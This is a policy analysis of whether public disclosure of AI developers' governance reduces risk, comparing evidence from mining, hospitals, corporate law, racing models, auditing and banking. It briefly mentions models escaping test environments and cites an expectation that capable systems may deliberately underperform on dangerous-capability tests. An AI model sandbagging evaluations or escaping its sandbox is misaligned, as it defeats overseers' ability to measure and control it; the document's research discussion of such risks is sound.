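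Later reviews are more favourable to public reporting in medicine. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, examined 45 studies and found "moderate" evidence that it improves care, which they defined as more than half of the studies finding a significant benefit. They rated only nine of the studies as high quality. In one of those nine, a randomised American trial, information about hospitals' caesarean rates did not affect where women chose to give birth. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, report modest gains in some outcomes but still list avoidance of high-risk patients among the side effects.

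### Ownership and governance rules

Until 1964, large American companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges did not have to disclose as much as listed ones. Congress then required them to publish regular accounts, information for shareholder votes, and their insiders' shareholdings and trades. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006) that shares in the companies most affected gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those of similar companies that already disclosed this information, from when the law was proposed to when it took effect.

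Greenstone and colleagues concluded that disclosure had probably made managers focus more on shareholders' returns, though they could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at insiders' expense. This is good evidence that governance disclosure can change how managers behave. It gives less reason to expect improvements in safety, because an AI developer that focused more on shareholders' returns might release models sooner.

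Britain's governance code for listed companies works by "comply or explain". A company can ignore a recommendation, such as having enough independent directors, if it tells shareholders why. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud followed 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010). Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that told shareholders very little. In a related study, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest. A regulator that only counted how many recommendations each company followed would have marked down some of the best performers.

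Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of listed companies to assess and report on their controls over financial reporting. Auditors of larger companies must also give their own opinion. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could wait several years before complying. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the costs of compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

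Managers did not always report weaknesses in their companies' internal controls. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed those weaknesses when the errors occurred, even though the companies had legal duties, auditors and a regulator. AI developers describe their safety procedures with much less outside checking.

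Britain's rules on overseas property owners show how much disclosure can depend on definitions. Since 2022, overseas companies that hold British property have had to register their beneficial owners. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues, found that essential information about owners was missing or closed to the public for roughly 70% of about 152,000 properties. Much of this was legal, because the government had chosen, for example, not to publish details of trusts. New York's ownership filing for AI developers may have a similar gap, since it would probably leave out Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

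Disclosure of top salaries has had mixed results. Alexandre Mas found in *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017) that when California made cities post salaries online, the pay of top city managers fell by about 7% relative to cities that had already done so. Their quit rate rose by 75%. But when he studied the 1934 law that first made American companies disclose executives' pay, he found no fall in chief executives' average pay. This may be because voters can punish a mayor for an extravagant salary, while company boards tend to set pay by comparison with other companies. Neither study measured whether the organisations were better run.

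### Conditions for success

The table compares the main cases by who established the facts and who could respond to them.

| Disclosure | Who establishes the facts | Who could respond | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records in financial reports | Government inspectors | Investors, managers | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
| Press releases about workplace violations | Government inspectors | Workers | As much extra compliance as 210 inspections |
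| Restaurant grades in King County | Government inspectors | Diners | No detectable fall in illness |
| Toxic releases | The factories | Investors, neighbours, journalists | Large reported falls, only partly confirmed by monitors |
| Death rates after bypass surgery | Hospitals, with adjustment by the state | Patients, insurers, surgeons | More surgery for healthier patients, worse outcomes for sicker ones |
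| 1964 securities rules | The companies | Investors | Higher share prices |
| British governance code | The companies | Investors | More compliance, weak explanations |

The two clearest successes rely on facts that someone outside the company had already established. They also use measures that need little interpretation, such as citations and fines. Investors could sell shares and workers could pressure their employer, so the people who learned about a violation could penalize the company for it. Citations and injuries also happen often enough for managers to see their record change and for researchers to see whether a rule is working.

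Restaurant grades also meet most of these conditions. Officials inspect the kitchens, the grade is a single letter or phrase, and diners can eat elsewhere. But the grades did not produce a measurable fall in illness in King County, so these conditions make disclosure more likely to work but do not guarantee that it will. Grades also depend on how strictly an inspector marks, and a kitchen's marks may be only loosely related to whether its customers fall ill. The surgical reports had a better measure of harm, but surgeons could influence who was counted.

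This weakens Fung and colleagues' account of effective disclosure, because Los Angeles was its model case. Presenting simple facts at the moment of choice, as they advise, may still get people's attention. But reducing harm also requires that the organisation can't improve the published figure more easily than it can improve safety.

### Rare harms and written procedures

The harms that people most fear from AI are rare, or have never happened, so nobody could measure a 13% fall in them. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of four years passing without one would be 82% if a disclosure rule did nothing and 90% if it halved the risk. Four quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence that the rule had worked. Even if each developer's yearly risk were 10%, the chances would be 12% and 36%, and four quiet years would still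 be weak evidence.

Food poisoning is far more common than this, yet researchers still struggle to measure it. Ho and colleagues point out that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so a sound study can miss even a large effect. The researchers had to use reported illnesses in King County because it had too few admissions.

More frequent events could serve as a substitute. Mine owners disclose broken safety rules as well as deaths, and AI developers could similarly disclose how often a model escaped its test environment or a release skipped a required review. If California's allegations about OpenAI are right, such events are common enough to count. Disclosing them would also help show whether a company follows its published procedures.

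A fall in these events would not prove that the risk of catastrophe had fallen. Researchers have questioned whether obeying mine-safety rules prevents accidents, so Christensen and colleagues counted injuries separately from citations. They could do this because miners are injured every year. For AI, researchers could at least check whether companies with fewer escapes also cause fewer smaller harms, such as break-ins at other firms, but they would have to assume that the habits that prevent these harms also prevent catastrophes.

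The small number of frontier developers also makes the effects of disclosure rules hard to measure. Christensen and colleagues could compare thousands of mines, whereas the main duties in SB 53 cover only a few large companies, which differ in many ways. Comparing companies just above and below a cutoff, such as OSHA's $40,000, would not help much because hardly any developers are close to SB 53's revenue threshold. Researchers would have to compare each company's record before and after a rule began. Without figures from before New York's law takes effect, it will be hard to tell what that law changed.

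Most governance disclosures also describe procedures, so they resemble the British code more than a mine's safety record. The code's history suggests that companies asked to describe or justify their arrangements will often produce standard text. Rice and Weber's findings suggest that managers may not admit when a procedure has failed. Both problems are reasons to ask for counts of decisions instead, although someone would still have to check the counts.

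Readers' power to act on disclosures may carry over better to AI. If employers improved safety because they feared their workers' reactions, AI developers should have at least as much reason to fear the reactions of their sought-after researchers. Investors are a less reliable source of pressure, because fines and closures can cost a dangerous mine's owner money, whereas a risky AI release might be profitable for years before anything went wrong.

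A law similar to the mining law could require each AI developer to put the main facts about its governance in a single annual filing, certified by its chief executive, even if most of them were already public. This would be a practical improvement because the information is often spread across safety frameworks, blog posts, legal agreements and court testimony. But Christensen and colleagues measured what publicity added to a system in which inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and can fine its owner or, in some cases, close it. No government agency inspects AI developers as closely, so a certified filing on its own would probably achieve less.

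## When disclosure could add to risk

Disclosure can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. After New York and Pennsylvania published hospitals' surgical death rates, some of the sickest heart patients fared worse. AI developers might also respond to disclosure in ways that put the public in more danger, for example by racing harder against a rival once they can see what it is doing.

### Knowing how close a rival is

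*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

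A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. The table gives the results for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Overall risk of disaster |
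|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The gap between the two, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it cut its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point, but so would its chance of causing a disaster. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to lower its safety level.

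When both teams' capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between them. If the leader is ahead by 0.9, it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk is 10%. If it is ahead by only 0.3, the risk is 70%, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it by neglecting safety.

Publicity can also make this race less dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's.

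The model also assumes that the side with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. Its model has a "decisiveness" setting that controls how much a small lead matters. At a setting of 6, a side whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only above roughly that setting. Below it, the danger of discovering a close race is outweighed by the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead, which lets both sides relax.

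Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the rush. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, revealed a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent.

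These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and nobody can directly measure how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end. If so, the case for publishing detailed capability information may weaken as AI advances.

### Knowing how careful a rival is

Governance disclosures mostly reveal how much caution a company has bound itself to, not how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues did not model binding commitments, but their scoring rule suggests what effect these would have. Suppose two bitter rivals have capabilities of 1 and 0.8. Without any commitment, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If everyone knows that the leader's safety committee will insist on full precautions, the leader's score falls to zero. The rival can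 then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk drops to about 20%.

The public is much safer in that example, but the careful company loses the race, so it has little reason to bind itself alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument for dropping the company's earlier promise to keep its own risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its being confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and it can hardly be confident without information about their safeguards. But news that a rival's chief executive can ignore the safety committee would give Anthropic a reason not to apply those commitments.

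*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 338 people that offers some support for both effects. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but could leave the winner with nothing. Each could see the other's previous choice. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Participants who had fallen behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

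This is weak evidence about disclosure itself. All participants could see their rival's choices, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding those choices would have been better. Fernández Domingos and Han also found these patterns only after their two preregistered hypotheses failed, and they caution against treating the patterns as causal.

The racing argument is therefore a good reason to be careful with facts about capability, but a much weaker reason to hide who can veto a release. Some facts about governance also reveal capability. If a developer announced that its board was reviewing a model with exceptional hacking skills, rivals would learn how advanced its models were. The developer could avoid this by publishing its review procedure immediately and the record of each decision after the model's release. Decisions about unreleased models would need a different deadline, because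 otherwise the developer could keep a decision secret by not releasing the model.

### Thieves, spies and blackmailers

A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the engineers who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to choose whom to bribe or threaten. Naming the people who approve releases could expose them to pressure too, although the most senior are usually public figures already. Zico Kolter, for example, is publicly known to chair OpenAI's safety committee.

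*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on computer security, where experience suggests that systems that rely on keeping their design secret do not stay safe for long. It recommends openness about general risks and more care with specific weaknesses, which companies should first report to whoever can fix them. For governance, this would mean that companies publish job titles and voting rules but withhold the names of engineers with access to the model weights and the hours when nobody is monitoring the weights.

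*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that 8 of 13 developers publicly described how they prevent people from copying or leaking the weights of their main model. Its researchers thought that this level of detail did little or no harm to security. This was an expert judgement, since they did not compare how often attackers targeted more and less open companies.

The usual answer to the security problem is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a regulator or evaluator gets the details. Charnock and colleagues propose this for internal models. Anthropic follows a version of it by publishing redacted reports on the risks of its models, which it also aims to have outsiders review.

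Tiers make public checking harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviewers working within AI companies, points out that if a review is entirely secret, the public cannot judge its scope, quality or conclusions, and the company faces no public pressure to fix the problems found. It describes a compromise in which a developer can block publication of the findings but must still disclose the review's purpose and dates. Outsiders would then know that a review took place and could ask why its findings were not published.

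A company that can redact passages for security can also redact ones that are merely embarrassing. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, allows the company to redact or summarise published results to protect "intellectual property or safety". Readers cannot tell which reason applies to a missing paragraph. An independent reviewer who had seen the full text could at least tell them whether the missing material would change their conclusions.

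### False assurance

A detailed description of a safety committee could make outsiders less watchful than if they knew nothing. The AI Safety Index, which relied on documents from before the Hugging Face attack, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and an official who trusted that ranking would have been falsely reassured.

People may also respond badly to disclosures that ought to make them suspicious. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied what happens when an adviser admits to a conflict of interest. They had 147 students take part in estimating the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the suggestion, and then the jar itself for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator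 guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results:

| Advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates (hidden) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

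Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse by $4. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or may have done so to offset the scepticism they expected. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Their average estimate was close to the true value, but only because students tended to underestimate the jars' value, and their individual guesses were further from it.

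A second experiment in the dissertation, with 261 people, used local houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 when their incentive was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the main study from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which also involved house prices, and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. She found little or no effect on recipients' estimates, but across the two studies combined, recipients earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

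Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several in which people could see how accurate past advice had been, or could punish bad advisers. They doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because the experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is fair. It also applies to AI, where outsiders may wait years for an incident to reveal whether a company's assurances were accurate. Reputation may not solve the problem either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, found that compulsory disclosure could make matters worse even when advisers had a reputation to protect.

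The coin experiment is only a loose guide to governance transparency, because its advisers disclosed a reason to distrust them, while a company that describes its safety committee is usually trying to earn trust. The closest parallel is a developer that admits its chief executive can overrule the committee and then feels freer to let that happen because it has already told everyone.

Disclosure can also persuade people to avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) quotes George Loewenstein, one of the coin experiment's designers, arguing that doctors are unlikely to accept a free pen or calendar if they have to disclose it. A director of an AI company might give up a small stake in a supplier, but is less likely to give up a seat on the company's board. Cain and Banker warn that relying on disclosure may displace efforts to remove conflicts. The attorneys general of California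 and Delaware avoided this mistake at OpenAI by asking for more separation between its two boards rather than accepting a published list of directors who sat on both.

### Frankness inside the company

Directors who expect outsiders to read their minutes may write shorter ones. Similarly, a safety researcher might raise a doubt in conversation instead of in an email, and the company could lose a written warning that would have reached someone with the power to act.

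Charnock and colleagues warn that companies might also examine themselves less closely, but do not measure this. Cain concludes more generally that people try to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure duty, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. Ilya Sutskever's disappearing memo shows that senior people at an AI developer sometimes avoid leaving records, although OpenAI had no duty to publish the memo.

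Directors also have reasons to keep good records, such as being able to defend their decisions in court. A disclosure rule could preserve that incentive by covering decisions and brief reasons for them, but not the discussions beforehand. It would also need to require companies to keep the underlying records, because otherwise a company could comply without keeping anything an auditor could check.

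Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies will be more open with outside reviewers who agree not to publish. This is plausible when reviewers are examining a technical fault that the company wants to fix, but less so when they are examining the conduct of the person who hired them.

### Costs for smaller developers

If preparing governance reports cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million, but 20% for one with sales of $10 million. Small companies might then leave the field, or move their few safety specialists from testing to writing the reports.

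Charnock and colleagues expect reporting on internal models to cost the most at the start, when a company has to list its models and set up a process, but they do not estimate the amount. The best comparison from other industries is the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal financial controls, which reduced the market value of small companies overall. Stating who can approve or block a release costs far less than assessing financial controls, and a small company may have only one person to name.

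SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act largely avoid the problem through their $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. But a small company could build a dangerous model before it had much revenue, so it might be reasonable to require a short ownership and approval statement from any company training a model above the computing threshold.

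Driving small developers out would not necessarily make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example with public capabilities, adding three more teams raises the risk from 42% to 67%. But their model leaves out the disadvantages of having fewer companies, such as giving more power to the executives of those that remain.

### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and courts can treat exchanges of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. Fear of a lawsuit could discourage developers from sharing information that would make them safer.

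The antitrust risk depends on what companies share and how. A company that publicly states that a board committee can block a release reveals no prices and promises nothing to a rival. If two companies privately exchanged release dates and each then delayed a model, customers could argue that the companies had agreed to limit supply. Commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour carry a risk between these two. A company can adopt and publish one on its own, but it may be tempted to call a rival to find out whether the condition has been met.

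A regulator could remove that temptation by collecting each developer's account separately and publishing the parts that are safe to disclose to everyone at once. Developers could then check one another's safeguards without talking privately. They would still need legal advice or government permission before agreeing to hold back a model together.

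## What disclosure adds when other safeguards exist

A developer that discloses how it makes decisions may also have to answer to regulators, auditors, safety testers and courts. Disclosure adds little if these bodies would have found the same problems anyway, but it could add a lot if they can act on what it reveals.

### Expert opinion

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 specialists to rate 27 safeguards, including governance transparency, and 76 did so. The researchers told them to assume ideal enforcement and asked whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. The respondents then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

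The table shows how many somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would be effective, and how many included it in their ten.

| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Harm to democratic processes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Harmful bias | In chosen ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent governance structures | 67% | 61% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
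| Third-party audits of models before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |

Most respondents expected governance transparency to help, and none called it infeasible. When they rated the 27 measures one at a time, it ranked between 9th and 17th, depending on the risk. When they chose sets of measures, it ranked about 20th and appeared in slightly fewer than the 37% of sets expected from random picking.

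Uuk and colleagues suggest that disclosure may contribute less once other measures are in place, but warn that the difference could reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey. Experts could also choose only ten measures, which may have affected the result. An expert who had already chosen risk committees and internal auditors might have felt that governance was covered and used the remaining choices for something else.

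In their comments, respondents tended to favour measures that let outsiders check a company. Several valued audits and whistleblower protection because a company's own biases could lead it to overlook risks. Some objected to the survey's assumptions because a measure's real effect would depend on whether companies carried it out and whether anyone verified that they had.

It is also unclear whether respondents were rating public disclosure or confidential reports to a regulator. The paper's table of measures gives transparent governance and the sharing of safety cases the same description, which refers to disclosure to a regulator. This looks like an editing mistake, but the appendix does not reprint the descriptions that respondents saw. An earlier questionnaire, which 15 people answered before a workshop, referred to public disclosure.

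In their 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues asked what AI companies should do, not how much each practice would reduce risk. On a scale from −2 to 2, publishing a statement about governance scored 1.38 on average, close to the 1.39 average for all 50 practices. Third-party audits of governance scored 1.34, audits of models 1.80 and incident reporting 1.72. The researchers suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement with all the practices. People can support "governance audits" more easily than they can support giving a particular auditor the right to read the board's minutes.

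In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) presented 166 experts with 98 statements about the levels of risk or capability at which a developer should do more. Most participants agreed that a company that exceeds a threshold should say so publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. That is a serious gap, because the value of an announcement depends on what happens next.

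### Substitutes and complements

Two safeguards are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Governance transparency can be either. Suppose a company has a serious failing, such as an unwritten rule that lets one executive skip safety reviews. A simple formula gives the value of disclosure:

value = t × r × (1 − a)

Here t is the chance that disclosure exposes the failing, r is the chance that someone can then act on it, and a is the chance that an audit would have found it anyway. The result is the chance that disclosure leads to a correction that would not otherwise have happened. The numbers below are invented.

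| Situation | t | r | a | Value of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have little power and there is no audit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| A regulator has strong powers but there is no audit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A regulator has strong powers and there is a good audit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.072 |

The regulator makes disclosure eight times as valuable, so regulation and disclosure are complements here. The audit then removes 70% of that value, so audits and disclosure are substitutes. With both safeguards in place, disclosure is still worth more than twice as much as with neither. The audit would have to catch 87.5% of failings to bring the value of disclosure back down to 0.03, where it was without either safeguard.

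The formula leaves out the harm that disclosure can do, such as helping thieves or making a race worse. It also leaves out deterrence, which may stop a company that expects exposure from adopting the bad rule. It treats the chances as independent, but a failing that is easy to spot in a public document is probably easy for an auditor to find too.

The formula also omits any effect of disclosure on the audit itself, which makes disclosure look less useful than it is. A published procedure gives an auditor something definite to check, so it may make the audit more effective. Suppose disclosure raises the auditor's chance of finding the failing from 50% to 70%, and the regulator acts on 80% of the failings that are found. The chance of a correction rises from 40% to about 63%. Only 7 of those 23 percentage points count as a benefit of disclosure under the formula, because the rest are credited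 to the auditor.

Regulation can replace some public disclosure as well as complement it. An official who can demand a company's internal records needs its public statements less. If the law also required outside approval for every dangerous model, it would matter less which executive had approved it first. But somebody has to decide what the law should require, and Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers cannot make informed recommendations about internal deployment until they know how companies use their models. Public disclosure also lets people outside government see what the regulator should ask about.

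### Auditing the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It calls for independent experts to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine governance records and interview staff as well as test models. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures, so their employers could gain from the plan.

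Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in AI developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. Under their auditing plan, the public would get the auditor's conclusions, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report.

They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

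- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** would take progressively less on trust. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

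These levels suggest that audits do not yet replace much governance disclosure. In the formula's terms, a Level 1 audit might have a good chance of finding a weak safeguard in a model but very little chance of finding that an executive skips reviews. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 focused on technical systems, with comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first Level 1 audits.

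Even a much better auditor would need clear commitments to check, because a vague promise of senior review is hard to audit as well as to enforce.

Readers also need to know about the auditor, because otherwise they cannot tell a demanding audit from a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and making people wait before moving between auditor and developer. They also want a public body to oversee the auditors, as the United States has for auditors of company accounts.

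An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days if the company changes its model. Governance usually changes more slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest examining it in depth at intervals, with extra reviews after a serious incident or major release. A simple disclosure duty would help keep outsiders informed between those reviews. For example, if a developer had to announce within a week that its chief risk officer had left, outsiders would know that last year's audit was out of date on that point.

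A company may also leave a failing uncorrected after an audit finds it. Under the White House accord, the auditor has to report only to a committee of the company's own board, and if the committee ignores the auditor, the failing continues. The formula's figure for a should therefore include only the failings that an audit would get corrected. Publishing the auditor's main conclusions, and whether the company accepted them, would make it harder for the committee to ignore the auditor or hide its inaction.

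### Acting on test results

A technical evaluation protects people only if someone acts on the result. Suppose a test identifies 90% of dangerous models, but the chief executive holds back only 20% of those it identifies. The company then stops 18% of its dangerous models. A test that identified 99% would raise this to only about 20%. A rule requiring the company to hold back 80% of the models identified would raise it to 72%, even with the original test.

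The most direct way to create such a rule is to decide on the response before running the test. Campos and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its filters must block 99% of attempts to misuse it. If the model reaches 60% and the filters block only 90%, the company has to improve them or withhold the model.

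The right numbers depend on how much risk the company is willing to accept. In aviation, an American regulator set that limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues note that AI developers set theirs implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so often the only way to limit the danger is to limit what the model can do. A failed test may then mean giving up a product, so it matters a great deal who has the authority to give it up or to keep it despite the result.

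There is some evidence that developers act on test results. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Charnock and colleagues describe how government teams with access to unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. These cases are encouraging, but improving a filter costs far less than cancelling a model, so they are little evidence of what a chief executive would do if cancelling were the only safe response.

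Governance disclosure could become more important if tests become less reliable. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems may deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. A good result would then be weaker evidence of safety, and the company would have to rely more on judgement. Outsiders would have more reason to ask who made that judgement and whether that person's bonus depended on the system's release.

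### Lawsuits, insurance and insiders

The threat of liability gives a company a reason to respond to published warnings, because an executive who ignored one could look negligent in court. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies that behave well by documenting, before any accident, that they took reasonable care.

Liability alone is not a sufficient safeguard against systemic risk. A company with assets of $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. Its shareholders therefore have little financial reason to pay for precautions against the larger disaster. Courts also act mainly after the harm has occurred.

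Insurers could fill part of the gap because they set prices in advance. An insurer can demand governance information privately, which would partly replace public disclosure. But some insurers have excluded harm from AI, and one that covers only the first $1 billion of a loss has little reason to care about losses above that amount. Brundage and colleagues hope that standardised audits will give insurers enough data to offer more cover.

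Whistleblower protection partly substitutes for disclosure too, since an insider can reveal a failing that the company has not published. It also makes disclosure more reliable, because an employee can contradict a false statement. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 54% of respondents included whistleblower protection among the ten measures they chose, behind only third-party audits and incident reporting. Governance transparency may have looked less necessary to experts who assumed that insiders could speak freely.

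### Banks under the Basel rules

Bank regulators have long combined disclosure with stronger safeguards. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that countries put into their own law. Its 2004 agreement, known as Basel II, has three "pillars":

- **Capital requirements:** a bank must have enough capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The basic minimum is 8% of its assets after adjusting them for risk, so a bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets needs at least $8 billion.
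- **Supervision:** officials review each bank's risks and controls, and can require more capital than the minimum.
- **Public disclosure:** the bank publishes information about its capital, its risks and how it manages them, so that investors can penalise recklessness.

The third pillar also covers governance, requiring a bank to describe how it organises the staff who manage each main type of risk. Basel II also makes some disclosures a condition of privileges. A bank that wants to calculate its capital needs with its own models must get its supervisor's approval and publish information about how it uses them. It may withhold proprietary details, but must then publish more general information and explain why it left the details out.

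Lawmakers could apply both ideas to AI. They could let a developer rely on its own safety tests only if it disclosed who reviews the results and who can overrule the reviewers. They could also require the developer to explain each redaction.

Research is mixed on whether disclosure disciplines banks. In *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields* (1996), Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu studied the interest rates that American banks paid between 1983 and 1991 on subordinated debt, which is repaid only after depositors. They found that riskier banks paid higher rates, but only late in the period, once investors had become less confident of a government rescue. Investors had a reason to use information about risk only when they stood to lose money.

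Investors who notice a risk may still fail to change what managers do. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2002) compared movements in banks' share and bond prices with what managers did next, and found no strong evidence that investors regularly influenced managers. In the formula's terms, t may have been high while r was low.

More favourable evidence comes from Erlend Nier and Ursel Baumann, who studied 729 banks in 32 countries in *Market discipline, disclosure and moral hazard in banking* (2006). Banks that disclosed more held more capital relative to their risks. The link was weaker where governments were likely to rescue banks, which fits the idea that disclosure depends on readers who have something at stake. However, well-run banks may choose to disclose more, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of disclosure from the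 effect of good management.

Publicity can also change how supervisors behave. From 1989, American regulators had to publish their formal enforcement orders against banks. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found in *Observing Enforcement* (2022) that the regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner, especially where more people read newspapers. But the orders also contained more boilerplate, and the regulators relied more on signals the public could see. An AI regulator that received every report confidentially would not face this public pressure.

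Silicon Valley Bank had all three kinds of safeguard and still collapsed in March 2023. It met its capital requirements. Its accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Most depositors took little notice until the bank announced an emergency share sale, and the next day they withdrew $42 billion.

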